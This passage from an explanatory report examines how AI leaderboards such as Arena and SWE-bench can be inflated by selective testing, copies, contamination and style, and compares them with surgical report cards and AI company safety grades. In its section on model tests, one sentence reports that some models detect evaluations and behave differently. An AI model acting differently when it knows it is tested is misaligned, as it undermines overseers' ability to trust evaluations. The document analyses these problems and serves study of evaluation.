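Arena, then named LMArena, changed its rules soon after these disputes. Under its May 2025 policy (LMArena, 2025), if a developer had tested more than ten versions at once, the released model's score counted as "provisional" until the model had received 2,000 fresh votes. Arena also promised a public list of retired models and said it would publish all the votes behind the leaderboard so that others could reproduce it.

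By the following spring, Arena's rules were broader but less precise. Its *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), last updated in April, marks the score of any model tested anonymously before release as preliminary until it has "enough" fresh votes. The rule now covers developers who tested only two or three versions, but it no longer specifies how many votes are enough. The policy also addresses the problem with Maverick by requiring a developer that wants its score listed before the public release to confirm in writing that the tested and released models are identical. If they turn out to differ, Arena removes the model until it can be retested.

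The newest version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Developers may still test several versions privately, with no stated limit, and may withdraw one before its test ends. Arena sends the results of private tests only to the developer. But once Arena starts testing a public model, the developer can't stop the test, and Arena publishes the score.

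Singh and colleagues had asked Arena to publish the score of every version and to limit each developer to a fixed number of versions at a time, such as three. Arena adopted neither of these stricter rules, so readers still can't see how many versions a developer tried.

Fresh votes reduce this inflation. Suppose a model's score is 22 points too high after 1,000 private votes, and it then gets 2,000 new ones. If Arena counts all 3,000 equally, the excess falls to about 7 points. If it drops the private votes, the excess disappears, because the new votes played no part in choosing that version. But a score can attract attention on launch day, before many fresh votes have arrived, and readers may overlook the word "preliminary".

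Arena now shows a range of plausible ranks beside each model's exact rank, based on the margins of error. The ranges for two identical copies of a model would probably overlap, a sign that readers shouldn't take their order too seriously.

Arena itself now has more at stake in these rules. Its paid evaluation service had reached $100 million in annualized revenue by June 2026, according to *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (Constantin, 2026).

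### Entering near-copies in public

A developer can benefit from luck even without private tests. In *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas*, Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) study what happens when a developer publicly enters several copies of one model, or nearly identical versions, and cares only about its highest rank. They assume that voters behave exactly as the Bradley-Terry model predicts, so luck is the only problem.

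An extra copy of a model receives its own votes, which gives the developer another chance to be lucky. Hays and colleagues call this the lottery-ticket effect. The copy also gives every other model a new opponent, which can raise or lower their scores. The researchers prove that this new-competitor effect becomes small when there are many models and many votes for each pair. Under those conditions, another copy helps any model that has a real but uncertain chance of coming first on a leaderboard its developer cares about.

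When models are equally good, entering several copies of one can greatly raise a developer's chance of ranking first. If ten developers enter one model each, each developer has a 10% chance. If one of them enters five copies instead, it has 5 of the 14 entries, and its chance rises to 36%.

Hays and colleagues estimated how much copying could help on Arena by treating the published scores from January 1, 2026 as the models' true quality and simulating new votes. Some models gained seven or more places from a single extra copy. The gains were largest on specialized leaderboards, such as those for coding and expert questions, which had fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models. They were much smaller on the main text leaderboard, which had more votes. The very best and very worst models gained little on any leaderboard, partly because scores are less crowded at the extremes and a model near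 the top has few places left to gain.

These gains are possible because the models' scores are so close. The first-ranked model should beat the 20th in only 58% of votes, which corresponds to a lead of about 56 points. If the 20 models were evenly spaced, they would be about 3 points apart, so a lucky gain of 22 points could move a model up seven places.

As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose You-Rank-We-Rank, in which developers rank their own models before seeing the results. No model can then have a higher score than one its developer ranked above it. If it does, its score drops to match. Suppose a developer enters two identical copies, and luck gives one of them 1069 and the other 1052:

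| Which copy scores 1069 | Best score under current rules | Best score under You-Rank-We-Rank |
|---|---|---|
| The one the developer ranked first | 1069 | 1069 |
| The one the developer ranked second | 1069 | 1052 |
| Average of the two cases | 1069 | 1060.5 |

The copies are identical, so the developer can't know which will get the luckier score, and both cases are equally likely. The developer's average best score is 1060.5, the same as if it had entered one copy. This works even if Arena can't detect which models are copies.

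In the simulations, extra copies brought almost no gain under the new rule, though a few models could still rise by about two places because of the new-competitor effect. The overall ranking also became more accurate, unless developers made very large mistakes in ranking their own models.

Developers may still have a reason to rank their models dishonestly. Suppose a company's best model is closed and can't come first overall, but its second-best is open-weight and could lead the list of open models. If the company ranks them honestly, an unlucky score for the closed model will also pull down the open one. Hays and colleagues suggest applying the rule separately to each list, which removes this problem but could order the same two models differently on different lists. They also suggest ignoring the developer's ranking once there are enough votes to tell two models apart.

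The rule is also weaker on a leaderboard that accepts new models all the time. A developer could enter one copy, see its score, and then enter another and rank it above the first. The developer could repeat this until a copy scored well by chance, which would get around the requirement to choose in advance.

Others might try to manipulate the votes. Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) find in *Leaderboard Hacking* that vote-based rankings are vulnerable to this, and they propose defenses.

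### Inflated winners without any gaming

A winning score tends to be too high even if each developer enters only one model, because the leader is still the best of many entries. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues measure this "winner's curse" on 14 benchmarks in *SOTA or Luck?* (2026). One is SWE-bench Verified, in which AI systems try to fix 500 real software problems. In a February 2026 snapshot with 173 entries, two systems tied for first at 79.2%.

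To estimate how much of that was luck, Xu and colleagues repeatedly drew random samples from the 500 tasks and re-ranked the systems on each. They measured how far each sample's winner scored above its own full-test score, then scaled the difference down because luck matters more in a small sample. They estimate that the leaders' scores were 0.9 percentage points too high, which would put them at 78.3%.

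New records are often set by smaller gains than this. The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those increases were less than 0.9 points. In the repeated samples, the tied leaders each came first about 30% of the time, and the third-ranked system came first 26% of the time. Xu and colleagues put 13 systems in a leading group that the test can't reliably separate, but that number depends on their assumptions. The tasks come from 12 software projects, and only four systems remained in the group when Xu and colleagues assumed that results on tasks from the same project rise or fall together.

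The estimated excess ranged from 0.09 points on a benchmark with 988 tasks to 3.86 on one with 50. To check the method, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half at random, chose the winner on one half and scored it on the other. The winner's score on the first half was off by an average of 2.38 points before the correction and 0.73 after.

Xu and colleagues mainly advise benchmark designers to use more tasks. Among closely matched models, the excess shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks, so halving it takes about four times as many. SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,000 tasks to reduce its excess from 0.9 points to 0.45, and about 40,000 to reduce it to 0.1. The 50-task benchmark would need about 750 to go from 3.86 points to 1. Beyond a certain size, publishing margins of error and groups of similar models is probably more practical than adding tasks. Xu and colleagues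 also advise developers not to claim a record unless their lead is larger than the estimated excess.

Keeping the questions secret doesn't prevent this kind of error, because it comes from chance, not preparation. The correction also can't account for versions a developer tested but never entered. A company that submits the best of 27 private versions adds a selection effect that doesn't appear in the public results.

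### Training on the test

Developers have become good at raising scores, a step-by-step process the industry calls hill-climbing. Lambert (2026) writes in *Artificial Analysis v5 and the benchmarker's dilemma*, "Hill-climbing is easy, knowing what to hill-climb is hard."

The crudest way to raise a score is contamination, in which a test's questions and answers end up in a model's training data. This can happen by accident, because developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet. Suppose a model can solve 60% of the questions on a test but has memorized the answers to a random tenth of the test. It will score 64%, although its ability hasn't changed.

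Artificial Analysis found little sign of contamination on its public benchmark of factual questions, so public tests don't always become contaminated. But contamination may be more common on benchmarks that have been public for longer or that developers care about more.

Many requests on Arena are repeats, even though users write their own, which makes it easier to memorize than it might seem. Singh and colleagues examined 197,217 requests that Cohere's models received between November 2024 and April 2025 and found that about 20% were duplicates or near-duplicates. Of the December requests, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January, or 9% counting near-duplicates.

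A developer with last month's requests could therefore prepare for part of next month's. If training raised a model's win rate from 50% to 80% on 9% of requests and changed nothing else, its overall win rate would rise to 52.7%, which would add about 19 points to its rating. The real effect would probably be smaller, because LMArena's policy was to discard some copies of the most frequently repeated requests.

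### What training on Arena data changed

To measure the benefit of Arena data, Singh and colleagues trained three copies of a small Cohere model that differed only in how much of their training material came from Arena. They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult requests from Arena users. Another AI model judged each answer against one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge.

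| Share of training material from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard | Score on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, but general knowledge didn't improve. Singh and colleagues conclude that the gains were specific to Arena and might have been larger with more data. They made little effort to optimize the training, and they believe some companies have five to ten times as much Arena data.

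Arena objected that ArenaHard differs from Arena because its questions are fixed and an AI model judges the answers. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with Arena's rankings. But this correlation may not hold for a model trained on Arena data, which might improve more with the AI judge than with human voters. The experiment is good evidence that training on Arena data helps a model on a similar test, but it doesn't show how many places a developer could gain on Arena itself.

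The MMLU result also doesn't show that the improvement was worthless. MMLU measures knowledge, and a model can get better at explaining things or following instructions without learning new facts. Real people wrote the Arena requests, so a model that has learned to answer them well may be more useful to people with similar requests. A better check would have been to ask people to compare the three copies' answers to new requests from outside Arena.

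### Styles that win votes

A model can also win votes through the length and formatting of its answers. In August 2024, LMSYS, the research group then running Arena, introduced rankings that adjust for an answer's length and its use of headings, bold text and lists (LMSYS, 2024). These "style control" rankings estimate each feature's effect on votes together with each model's strength. Suppose one of two equally good models writes longer answers and wins 60% of their matchups, which would normally put it about 70 points ahead. If answers that much longer generally win 60% of votes between equally good models, the adjustment gives the two models the same score.

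The adjustment can unfairly lower the score of a model whose answers are longer because they contain more useful detail. It also covers only the features LMSYS chose to count, so a developer could still gain from others, such as flattery or a confident tone.

It is hard to tell how often Arena voters choose style over substance. Surge AI checked 500 Arena votes and disagreed with 52% of them. One of its examples is a winning answer about *The Wizard of Oz* that contained an invented quotation. Picking between two answers at random would produce disagreement about half the time, so votes like these would carry almost no information about quality as Surge AI sees it. But Surge AI sells a competing form of human judgment, and people can reasonably disagree about which of two good answers is better. If its sample contained many close calls, the 52% figure would be weak evidence about Arena's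 votes in general.

Users have also noticed models that seem better on Arena than in practice. The Decoder reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, became suspicious when a Gemini model ranked first by a wide margin but did worse than he expected when he used it. Claude 3.5, which he considered one of the best models for everyday work, ranked much lower. This is one person's experience, and his needs may differ from those of a typical Arena voter.

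### When preparing for a test is legitimate

Training for a test is legitimate when it teaches the skill the test is supposed to measure. A developer that sees its model fail at coding problems and trains it on thousands of other coding problems is responding to the ranking as one would hope. The model should then do better on new problems, including ones from a different source. If it improves only on the published questions, it has probably memorized them.

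Learning a test's format falls in between. A model may answer a question correctly but lose the point because it writes a paragraph where the test expects a single letter. Training can fix this, and the new score will be a better measure of the model's ability. But if only some developers do this training, comparisons become unfair, because a model trained on the format can rank above a more capable one that wasn't.

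Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026) study this competition as a game in which developers invest in training for a particular benchmark. According to Fleisig and colleagues, the paper analyzes a remedy called "tune-before-test", in which every model gets the same preparation for a test before anyone compares the results. Developers then gain less from preparing in advance, and a model that was only unfamiliar with the format has a chance to catch up. The remedy is easiest to apply to open-weight models, because the organizers can train those themselves. For closed models, they would need the developers' cooperation.

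## When rankings lead to real improvement

An AI developer can climb a leaderboard by training its model on the skill the test measures, and people can climb a ranking by getting better at their work. The best evidence that people do improve this way comes from heart surgery. Deaths after bypass operations fell sharply in New York once the state began to collect and publish results, although they also fell in places that did not publish results.

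### The fall in New York's death rate

Hannan and colleagues (1994) followed all 57,187 New Yorkers who had bypass surgery without another major heart procedure from 1989 to 1992. The share who died in the hospital fell 21%, from 3.52% to 2.78%. Patients' records also showed more illness over time, so the risk-adjusted rate fell much more, by 41%, from 4.17% to 2.45%. But hospitals were recording many more risk factors in those years, and some of the extra illness probably existed only in the records. If patients did become sicker, but by less than the records suggest, the true improvement lies between 21% and 41%.

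*The effects of New York's bypass surgery provider profiling* (Peterson, DeLong and colleagues, 1998) avoids the recording problem by using unadjusted death rates for Medicare patients. Between 1987 and 1992, the share who died within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33% in New York and by 19% nationwide. New York's 1992 death rate was therefore about 17% lower than it would have been had it followed the national trend. But the comparison starts two years before New York began collecting data, so part of the extra decline may have come before then.

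Massachusetts complicates the case for publication. It had no statewide reports at the time, yet Ghali, Ash and colleagues (1997), in *Statewide quality improvement initiatives and mortality after cardiac surgery*, found that its risk-adjusted death rate fell by 35% from 1990 to 1992 and by 42% from 1990 to 1994. They also found that Medicare death rates followed generally similar trends in Massachusetts, New York and the country as a whole, which is hard to reconcile with Peterson and colleagues' result. The choice of years may explain some of the conflict. The Massachusetts figures start in 1990, a year into New York's program, so a comparison based on them would miss any early gain in New York.

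New Jersey started its program later, so it provides a useful check. In *Provider profiling and quality improvement efforts in coronary artery bypass graft surgery*, Hannan compared regions of the United States from 1994 to 1999. New Jersey was the only region to start a program in those years, and the only one to depart from the common trend, as its death rate fell significantly.

New York's program probably saved lives, but the 41% figure greatly overstates its effect, since deaths were falling elsewhere too. Publication was only part of the program. *Are Two Report Cards Better than One?* (Zhang, 2011) reports that a state committee reviewed hospitals and surgeons with very high death rates and could ask them to stop operating for a time. Two hospitals suspended bypass surgery, one for four months and the other for a year.

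### Surgeons who stopped operating

A state's results can improve because its worst surgeons leave. *The predictive accuracy of the New York State coronary artery bypass surgery* (Jha and Epstein, 2006) found that surgeons with the highest death rates were much more likely than others to retire or leave practice after each report. MDedge's *Bad Grades on CABG Report Card Don't Affect Hospital Market Share* reports that 20% of surgeons in the worst quarter stopped performing bypasses in New York, compared with 5% of the rest.

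Some of these surgeons would have left anyway. The 31 who stopped performing bypasses in New York had a median age of 61, and 10 of the 18 who answered a survey said the report hadn't influenced them. Of the 25 whom Jha and Epstein traced, nine were still performing bypasses outside New York, so some of New York's improvement may have been offset by worse results in other states.

Departures can explain only a small part of the fall in deaths. One-fifth of the worst quarter of surgeons is 5% of all surgeons. If they performed 5% of the operations and their patients' death rate was 2 percentage points higher than their replacements', their leaving would lower the statewide rate by 0.1 points. The actual fall from 1989 to 1992 was 0.74 points. Hannan, Kumar and colleagues, in *The Decline in Coronary Artery Bypass Graft Surgery Mortality in New York State*, found that risk-adjusted deaths fell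 both among surgeons who operated often and among those who operated rarely.

Luck plays a large part in an individual surgeon's results, so a report can drive out competent surgeons. Epstein warned that this would be "extraordinarily disruptive", according to the Commonwealth Fund's *Patients May Be Making Fatal Mistake Ignoring Bypass Ratings* (2006).

### Patients who chose differently

Publication could also save lives by steering patients to better surgeons. Dana Mukamel and colleagues compared the surgeons older New Yorkers used in 1991, before surgeons' death rates were published, with those they used in 1992. A higher death rate lowered a surgeon's odds of getting a patient by about 7% to 8%. High prices and long experience, which patients may have taken as signs of quality, mattered less than before. Patients from richer and better-educated neighborhoods were more likely to get a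 surgeon with a low death rate. Cardiologists were as likely as before to stay with the surgeons they already used.

Other studies found smaller effects or none. Jha and Epstein found no link between the results of hospitals or surgeons and their later share of patients. Hospitals that New York identified as having high death rates lost about a tenth of their bypass patients in the first year, but Cutler and colleagues found no significant gain in patients at hospitals with unusually low death rates.

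The hospitals that the state named also seem to have improved, and this probably mattered more than patients going elsewhere. Their risk-adjusted death rate had averaged 3.82%, and Cutler and colleagues estimate that it fell by 1.2 percentage points in the following year. If such a hospital had 50 patients a month and five of them went instead to hospitals with the average death rate of 2.55%, that would prevent less than one death a year. Cutting the risk of the other 45 by 1.2 points would prevent more than six.

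Part of that improvement was probably bad luck ending, because the state tends to name hospitals that have just had an unusually poor period. Even if only half of the improvement was real, that half would still have prevented about four times as many deaths as the switching did.

### Giving the hard cases to better surgeons

Zhang repeats an example from Mark Chassin, one of the officials behind New York's reports. A hospital reviewed its results and found that planned operations filled its best surgeon's schedule. Most urgent cases, usually the harder ones, went to two surgeons who weren't well trained in adult heart surgery. The hospital hired someone to take over some of the planned operations, gave its best surgeon more of the hard cases and asked the other two surgeons to stop performing bypasses.

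To find out how common this was, Zhang used the fact that New York published hospitals' death rates a year before surgeons'. The study covers 10,282 bypass patients from 1986 to 1993 who came in as emergencies after a heart attack and so had little say in who operated on them. Zhang checked whether riskier patients became more likely to get one of their hospital's better surgeons.

Zhang found no statewide shift of hard cases to better surgeons in New York. In Manhattan and Brooklyn, where hospitals compete most, such a shift followed the hospital reports but disappeared once surgeons had scores of their own. This makes sense if good surgeons will take hard cases to help their hospital's score but not when doing so could hurt their own. The evidence is thin, however. The shift amounted to only about 0.2 percentage points in the surgeon's death rate, and it was smaller and less certain when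 Zhang compared these hospitals only with other teaching hospitals. Zhang also found it only after splitting the state into regions, which makes a chance result more likely.

Dranove and colleagues found evidence that the reports in New York and Pennsylvania also led to better matching of patients with hospitals, though sicker patients still fared worse overall.

### Professional pride

If few patients switch surgeons, surgeons have little financial reason to improve. *Information and Quality When Motivation Is Intrinsic* (Kolstad, 2013) tries to separate financial motives from the wish to do well, using Pennsylvania's first widely available report, released in 1998.

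The method relies on what surgeons didn't know beforehand. They could count their own patients' deaths, but they couldn't tell how many of the same patients would have died under an average surgeon. Suppose 3% of a surgeon's patients die, which is also the state average, and the surgeon believes this is normal for such cases. The report shows that the expected rate for these patients was only 2%, so the risk-adjusted rate is 3/2 × 3%, or 4.5%. The surgeon learns of the gap between 3% and 4.5% only from the report. Kolstad found that the size of this gap didn't predict any change in the number of patients, so a surgeon who responds to it is probably not motivated by money.

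Surgeons who learned that they were much worse than they had thought improved by about 0.6 percentage points more than those who learned nothing new, after adjusting for each surgeon's earlier death rate. The unadjusted difference was larger, about 2.5 points, because surgeons with very bad results tend to do better next time regardless of what they read.

Kolstad estimated the financial incentive separately, using the number of patients each surgeon stood to gain or lose because of the report. The table shows the average fall in surgeons' risk-adjusted death rates between 1994–95 and 2000, as estimated by the model.

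| Responses included in the model | Predicted fall, in percentage points | Part due to the report |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.07 | – |
| Response to profit | 0.19 | 0.12 |
| Response to the news | 0.52 | 0.45 |
| Both | 0.64 | 0.57 |

The response to the news was almost four times as large as the response to profit. The actual fall was 0.72 points.

Surgeons who got bad news also began to see fewer patients with diabetes and certain other conditions that the state recorded but left out of its risk model. Kolstad calculates that this could have lowered their death rates by at most 0.05 points, because those conditions added little risk. The calculation can't account for anything a surgeon noticed at the bedside that nobody wrote down.

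"Pride" may also be too narrow a word for what Kolstad measured, which includes every motive except money. A surgeon might have wanted to do better work, or feared what colleagues would say about a number anyone could look up. Kolstad suggests that publication matters less if surgeons respond to information about their peers, and that more clinical detail might help them more than simpler reports for patients. But these surgeons all got their results in public reports, so the study can't show that a confidential letter would have worked as well.

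### Superforecasters

The Good Judgment tournaments suggest that forecasters can get better too. The researchers, led by Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, randomly assigned some people to teams and others to work alone, and gave some brief training in probability. Both teamwork and training made forecasts more accurate.

The superforecasters, whom the researchers put in elite teams, stayed highly accurate two years in a row instead of slipping back toward the average. Mellers and colleagues concluded that such forecasters' skill is partly there to begin with and partly developed.

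It's hard to say how much the title contributed, because it came with talented teammates and a livelier exchange of information, and the researchers awarded it for accuracy rather than at random. All the forecasters also received scores, so the tournaments can't show how much being scored improved anyone's forecasts.

### Stars who compete with stars

All-Star stock analysts seem to try harder when another All-Star covers the same company. In *Does Competition between Stars Increase Output?* (2019), Aharoni, Shemesh and Zapatero examined the first forecast each star made for a company's annual earnings, from 2002 to 2015. Stars' errors were more than 20% smaller for companies that another star also covered. For a company that earned $2.00 a share, the difference is about 10 cents.

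Companies with several stars are larger and may be easier to predict, so the study also looked at companies that moved back and forth between having one star and having several, and found the same pattern. It then looked at cases where one of two stars lost the title. The magazine publishes its list in October, so until then the remaining star still believes they have a rival to beat. In the year after the list came out, the remaining star's errors grew, even if the demoted analyst kept covering the company. They didn't grow if another star still covered it.

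This is good evidence that stars care about beating each other, but they may not be doing more work in total. They could be spending more time on contested companies and less on the others they cover. Investors in companies with a single star would then get worse forecasts.

### Whether private feedback would do as well

If people respond mainly to learning how they compare, an organizer could share the comparisons privately and avoid some of the gaming. *Assessing The Effectiveness Of Peer Comparisons As A Way To Improve Health Care Quality* (2020) describes a trial in Hawaii in which primary care doctors received feedback on their own performance, and a randomly chosen group also saw how they compared with their peers. Quality scores rose about 3 percentage points more in that group.

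Ontario at first had no reports on deaths after bypass surgery, then introduced confidential reports, and later made them public. Risk-adjusted deaths fell by 29% after confidential reporting began, and in-hospital deaths fell faster than in the rest of Canada. Publishing the reports brought no further drop. This may be because Ontario's hospitals compete little for patients, or because they had already made the easiest improvements.

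But confidential reports don't always work. In *Effectiveness of Nonpublic Report Cards for Reducing Trauma Mortality*, Glance, Osler and colleagues (2014) studied hospitals that received private reports on deaths among injured patients. The reports did not reduce deaths, according to *Private Report Cards Don't Improve Trauma Mortality* in Becker's Hospital Review.

The most direct comparison comes from Wisconsin, where a group of employers published a report in 2001 on 24 hospitals in one part of the state. Hibbard, Stockard and Tusler (2005), in *Hospital Performance Reports*, randomly chose some of the state's other 98 hospitals to receive a private report and gave the rest nothing. Eight hospitals in the public report at first had worse-than-expected results in childbirth care, and two years later only one still did. In the private group, two-thirds of such hospitals still had poor results,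 and almost as many did in the group with no report.

That result is weaker evidence for publication than it seems, because the 24 hospitals were not chosen at random and eight is a small number. When Hibbard and colleagues compared average changes in all the hospitals' scores and adjusted for hospital size, private reports did as well as public ones. Public reports did better only after the researchers left out one large hospital whose results had worsened. The public report didn't shift patients between hospitals. Hospitals had expected it to affect their image but not their market share, so concern for their reputation probably motivated them.

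The largest randomized trial, *Effectiveness of Public Report Cards for Improving the Quality of Cardiac Care* (Tu, Donovan and colleagues, 2009), assigned 86 Ontario hospital organizations to have their results published in either January 2004 or September 2005. The reports covered 18 measures of care for heart attacks and heart failure, such as whether patients received recommended drugs. The first release got heavy news coverage, but the early group's overall scores rose only 1.5 percentage points more than the later group's for heart attacks and 0.6 points more for heart failure, and chance could easily explain both differences.

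The death rate for heart attacks, which the reports didn't include, was 2.5 percentage points lower in the early group. That would be a large benefit if it were real, but the result was barely statistically significant, and it is odd for deaths to fall so much when the measured care hardly changed. The trial may also have understated the effect of publication, because hospitals in the later group knew that researchers would check their results too and almost certainly saw the headlines.

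Publication seems most likely to add to improvement at hospitals near the bottom. New York's named hospitals improved while those with the best results did not, and in Wisconsin the contrast was sharpest among poor performers. Holmgren and Bates (2021), in *Association of Hospital Public Quality Reporting With Electronic Health Record Medication Safety Performance*, likewise found that hospitals improved significantly in the year after bad public feedback on the safety of their prescribing software.

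### What went with improvement

No trial has tested which features of a ranking help, so the best available guide is what the more successful programs had in common.

Rankings are more likely to lead to improvement when the people ranked can act on the measure. Among hospitals in Wisconsin's public report, those whose childbirth results improved had taken an average of 5.7 of seven possible steps to reduce complications, while those whose results stayed the same had taken 2.6. But the Ontario trial shows that a usable measure isn't enough. A hospital can easily change which drugs it gives, yet only two of the 18 measures improved significantly more in the early group, and chance alone would produce about one. The published results were also three to five years old, so a hospital could reasonably say it had already fixed the problem.

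People who are ranked also have to trust the adjustment for difficulty. A surgeon who thinks the model ignores how sick the patients were will blame the model for a bad score. Kolstad describes a New York hospital that had kept careful records of its own but thought its patients were sicker than they were. The state's figures corrected this and showed that the hospital's ordinary-looking death rate was actually poor. The hospital accepted the finding, studied its cases in detail and changed its practices, and its results improved.

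Finally, rankings are more likely to lead to improvement when those being ranked can't easily choose their cases. A hospital can't easily turn away a woman in labor, so better care is the main way to raise its childbirth score. Bypass surgeons have more freedom to refuse patients, as do cardiologists deciding on angioplasty, who seem to have used it. It also matters whether a program scores surgeons or hospitals, because passing a hard case to a colleague can protect a surgeon's own record but helps the hospital's only if the colleague is better.

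## Published safety scores for AI models and companies

A safety score is a published grade or number for how safely an AI model behaves or how well an AI company manages risk. New York's hospitals had to report every bypass operation, even if the patient died, but AI companies have much more freedom to decide what outsiders see. Their scores therefore depend on how much they disclose as well as on how careful they are.

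### Company grades

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine leading AI companies twice a year. The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. Its staff collect evidence on 37 indicators in six domains, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous abilities and how well it protects whistleblowers. Most of the evidence comes from the companies' own publications. The staff add news reports, results of outside tests and answers to a 35-question survey of the companies.

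Seven outside experts then give each company a letter grade in the domains they know best. The institute converts the letters to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 2.0 for a C and 0 for an F. It averages the experts' grades in each domain and then averages the six domain scores.

| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Summer 2026 score | Answered the 2026 survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 | Yes |
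| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 | Yes |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 | Yes |
| Z.ai | D | D− | 0.88 | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D− | D− | 0.87 | No |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 | No |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 | No |
| Mistral | – | F | 0.33 | No |

The experts decide for themselves how much each indicator matters, and so how much a gap in the evidence should count. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor safety practices from one that says little about them. For example, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek had not published safety frameworks, the documents in which companies explain how they will manage severe risks. The institute says their ratings largely reflect China's regulations. Yet Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud got a D− for safety frameworks and DeepSeek got an F.

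Grades have risen somewhat since the index's first edition in 2024. In that edition, Anthropic ranked first of six companies with a C, and the other five got a D+ or lower, including Meta, which failed, according to the forum post *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*. But the summer 2026 edition added indicators for serious incidents and military use, and a new expert joined the panel, so a company's grade could have changed even if its practices stayed the same.

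SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies how companies manage AI risks, rates only the companies' safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) describe its method in *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, which cover how a company identifies, measures and reduces risks and assigns responsibility for them.

SaferAI rated no company higher than "weak" in 2025. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. Anthropic and Google DeepMind had scored higher in October 2024. SaferAI's founder said Google DeepMind did some good safety research but made few firm commitments in its policies. SaferAI scores written commitments, so a company gets little credit for careful work it hasn't promised to continue and can get credit for a promise it later breaks.

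Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index measures disclosure directly, on a scale from 0 to 100. A company earns one point, for example, for naming its web crawler and explaining whether and how the crawler respects website owners' opt-out requests. As the criterion is worded, a company that openly ignored those requests could apparently earn the point too. OpenAI's crawler is GPTBot, which website owners can block, according to Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report*.

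*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) covers 13 companies. Seven, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, submitted reports about themselves, according to Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025). The researchers prepared reports for the other six, so a company couldn't avoid a score by not submitting a report.

Two of those six, xAI and Midjourney, each scored 14, among the lowest scores in the index's history. They disclosed nothing about their training data, their models' risks or what they do to reduce those risks, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. The institute says transparency in AI is declining and depends mainly on how much each company chooses to prioritize it.

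### Tests of models

Researchers can test a released model without relying on its developer's claims. The Future of Life Institute uses several such tests as evidence of current harms. Stanford's HELM Safety benchmark measures qualities such as fairness and resistance to harmful requests, and its AIR benchmark checks models against the risks named in government regulations and company policies. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, tests whether models stay honest under pressure and refuse the right requests, among other things.

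The industry group MLCommons launched another test, AILuminate, in December 2024. It measures how often a chatbot gives unsafe answers to prompts about 12 kinds of hazard, such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades the chatbot on a five-level scale from Poor to Excellent.

A test that counts only harmful answers would favor a model that refuses almost everything, much as a hallucination rate favors a model that rarely answers. Testing whether refusals are appropriate helps, but the organizer then has to decide how many needless refusals are as bad as one harmful answer.

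Some models can also tell when someone is testing them. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites joint work with OpenAI showing that this awareness affects how they behave.

### Why safety scores are hard to check

Many of the harms that safety scores are supposed to warn about are very rare or have never happened, so the scores are harder to check against outcomes than earnings forecasts or heart surgeons' ratings. An earnings forecast can be compared with actual earnings within about a year, and a surgeon's rating can be compared with how many patients survive the operation.

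Suppose testers have 10,000 conversations with a model and see no dangerous answers. If the true rate were 1 in 3,300, they would still have about a 5% chance of seeing none, so they can't confidently rule that rate out. At that rate, ten million real conversations would include about 3,000 dangerous answers. Testers can find more failures by choosing difficult prompts, but then the score no longer measures how often the model fails in ordinary use.

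The most extreme risks may never produce an outcome to compare with the grade. No company got more than a D+ in the index's existential safety domain, which covers how well companies have prepared for AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Ten years without a disaster wouldn't show that a company's F was wrong, because the company might have been lucky. No one can calculate an observed-to-expected ratio, as New York does for its surgeons, without events to count.

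The new indicator for major incidents does measure outcomes, but it relies on public reports. A company whose products attract more lawsuits and press attention may therefore seem more dangerous than one whose failures go unnoticed.

Companies also hold most of the evidence. The Future of Life Institute can't independently verify what companies say about themselves, so it has to assume that their official reports are true. It can't assess how much they spend protecting their models from theft, because they rarely disclose it. New York had a similar problem with surgeons' records of risk factors, but outsiders could at least check the medical charts and count the deaths.

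Where there is no outcome to count, a grade rests on judgment, and small differences of opinion can change it. OpenAI's 2.28 was 0.02 short of a C+. Suppose five experts graded each domain. If one of them had raised OpenAI by one step in one domain, such as from a C to a C+, its overall score would have risen by

0.3 ÷ (5 × 6) = 0.01.

Two such changes would have been about enough to keep its C+, and one could have closed the gap between Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the experts disagreed. But disagreements of this size wouldn't explain the gap between Anthropic and Mistral, which is over two full grades.

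Few people are qualified to judge AI companies, and some end up working for the companies they have scored. Kevin Klyman, who worked on Stanford's 2025 index, took a job at Google that October. The researchers say that they had finalized all the scores by then, that Klyman took no further part, and that a colleague reviewed Klyman's contributions.

### How companies have responded

The five companies that answered the Future of Life Institute's 2026 survey took the top five places, and the four that didn't answer took the bottom four. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it, but answering also helps a company's score, because taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing and the answers can fill gaps in the evidence for other indicators.

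By a rough calculation, this could be just enough to raise xAI, which had answered earlier surveys but not this one, from an F to a D−. If experts weighted the ten indicators equally, going from an F to an A on one of them would add 0.4 to the domain score and about 0.07 to the overall score, taking xAI from 0.65 to 0.72. The institute doesn't say why xAI didn't respond. The company may have been avoiding bad publicity or had nobody free to fill in the form.

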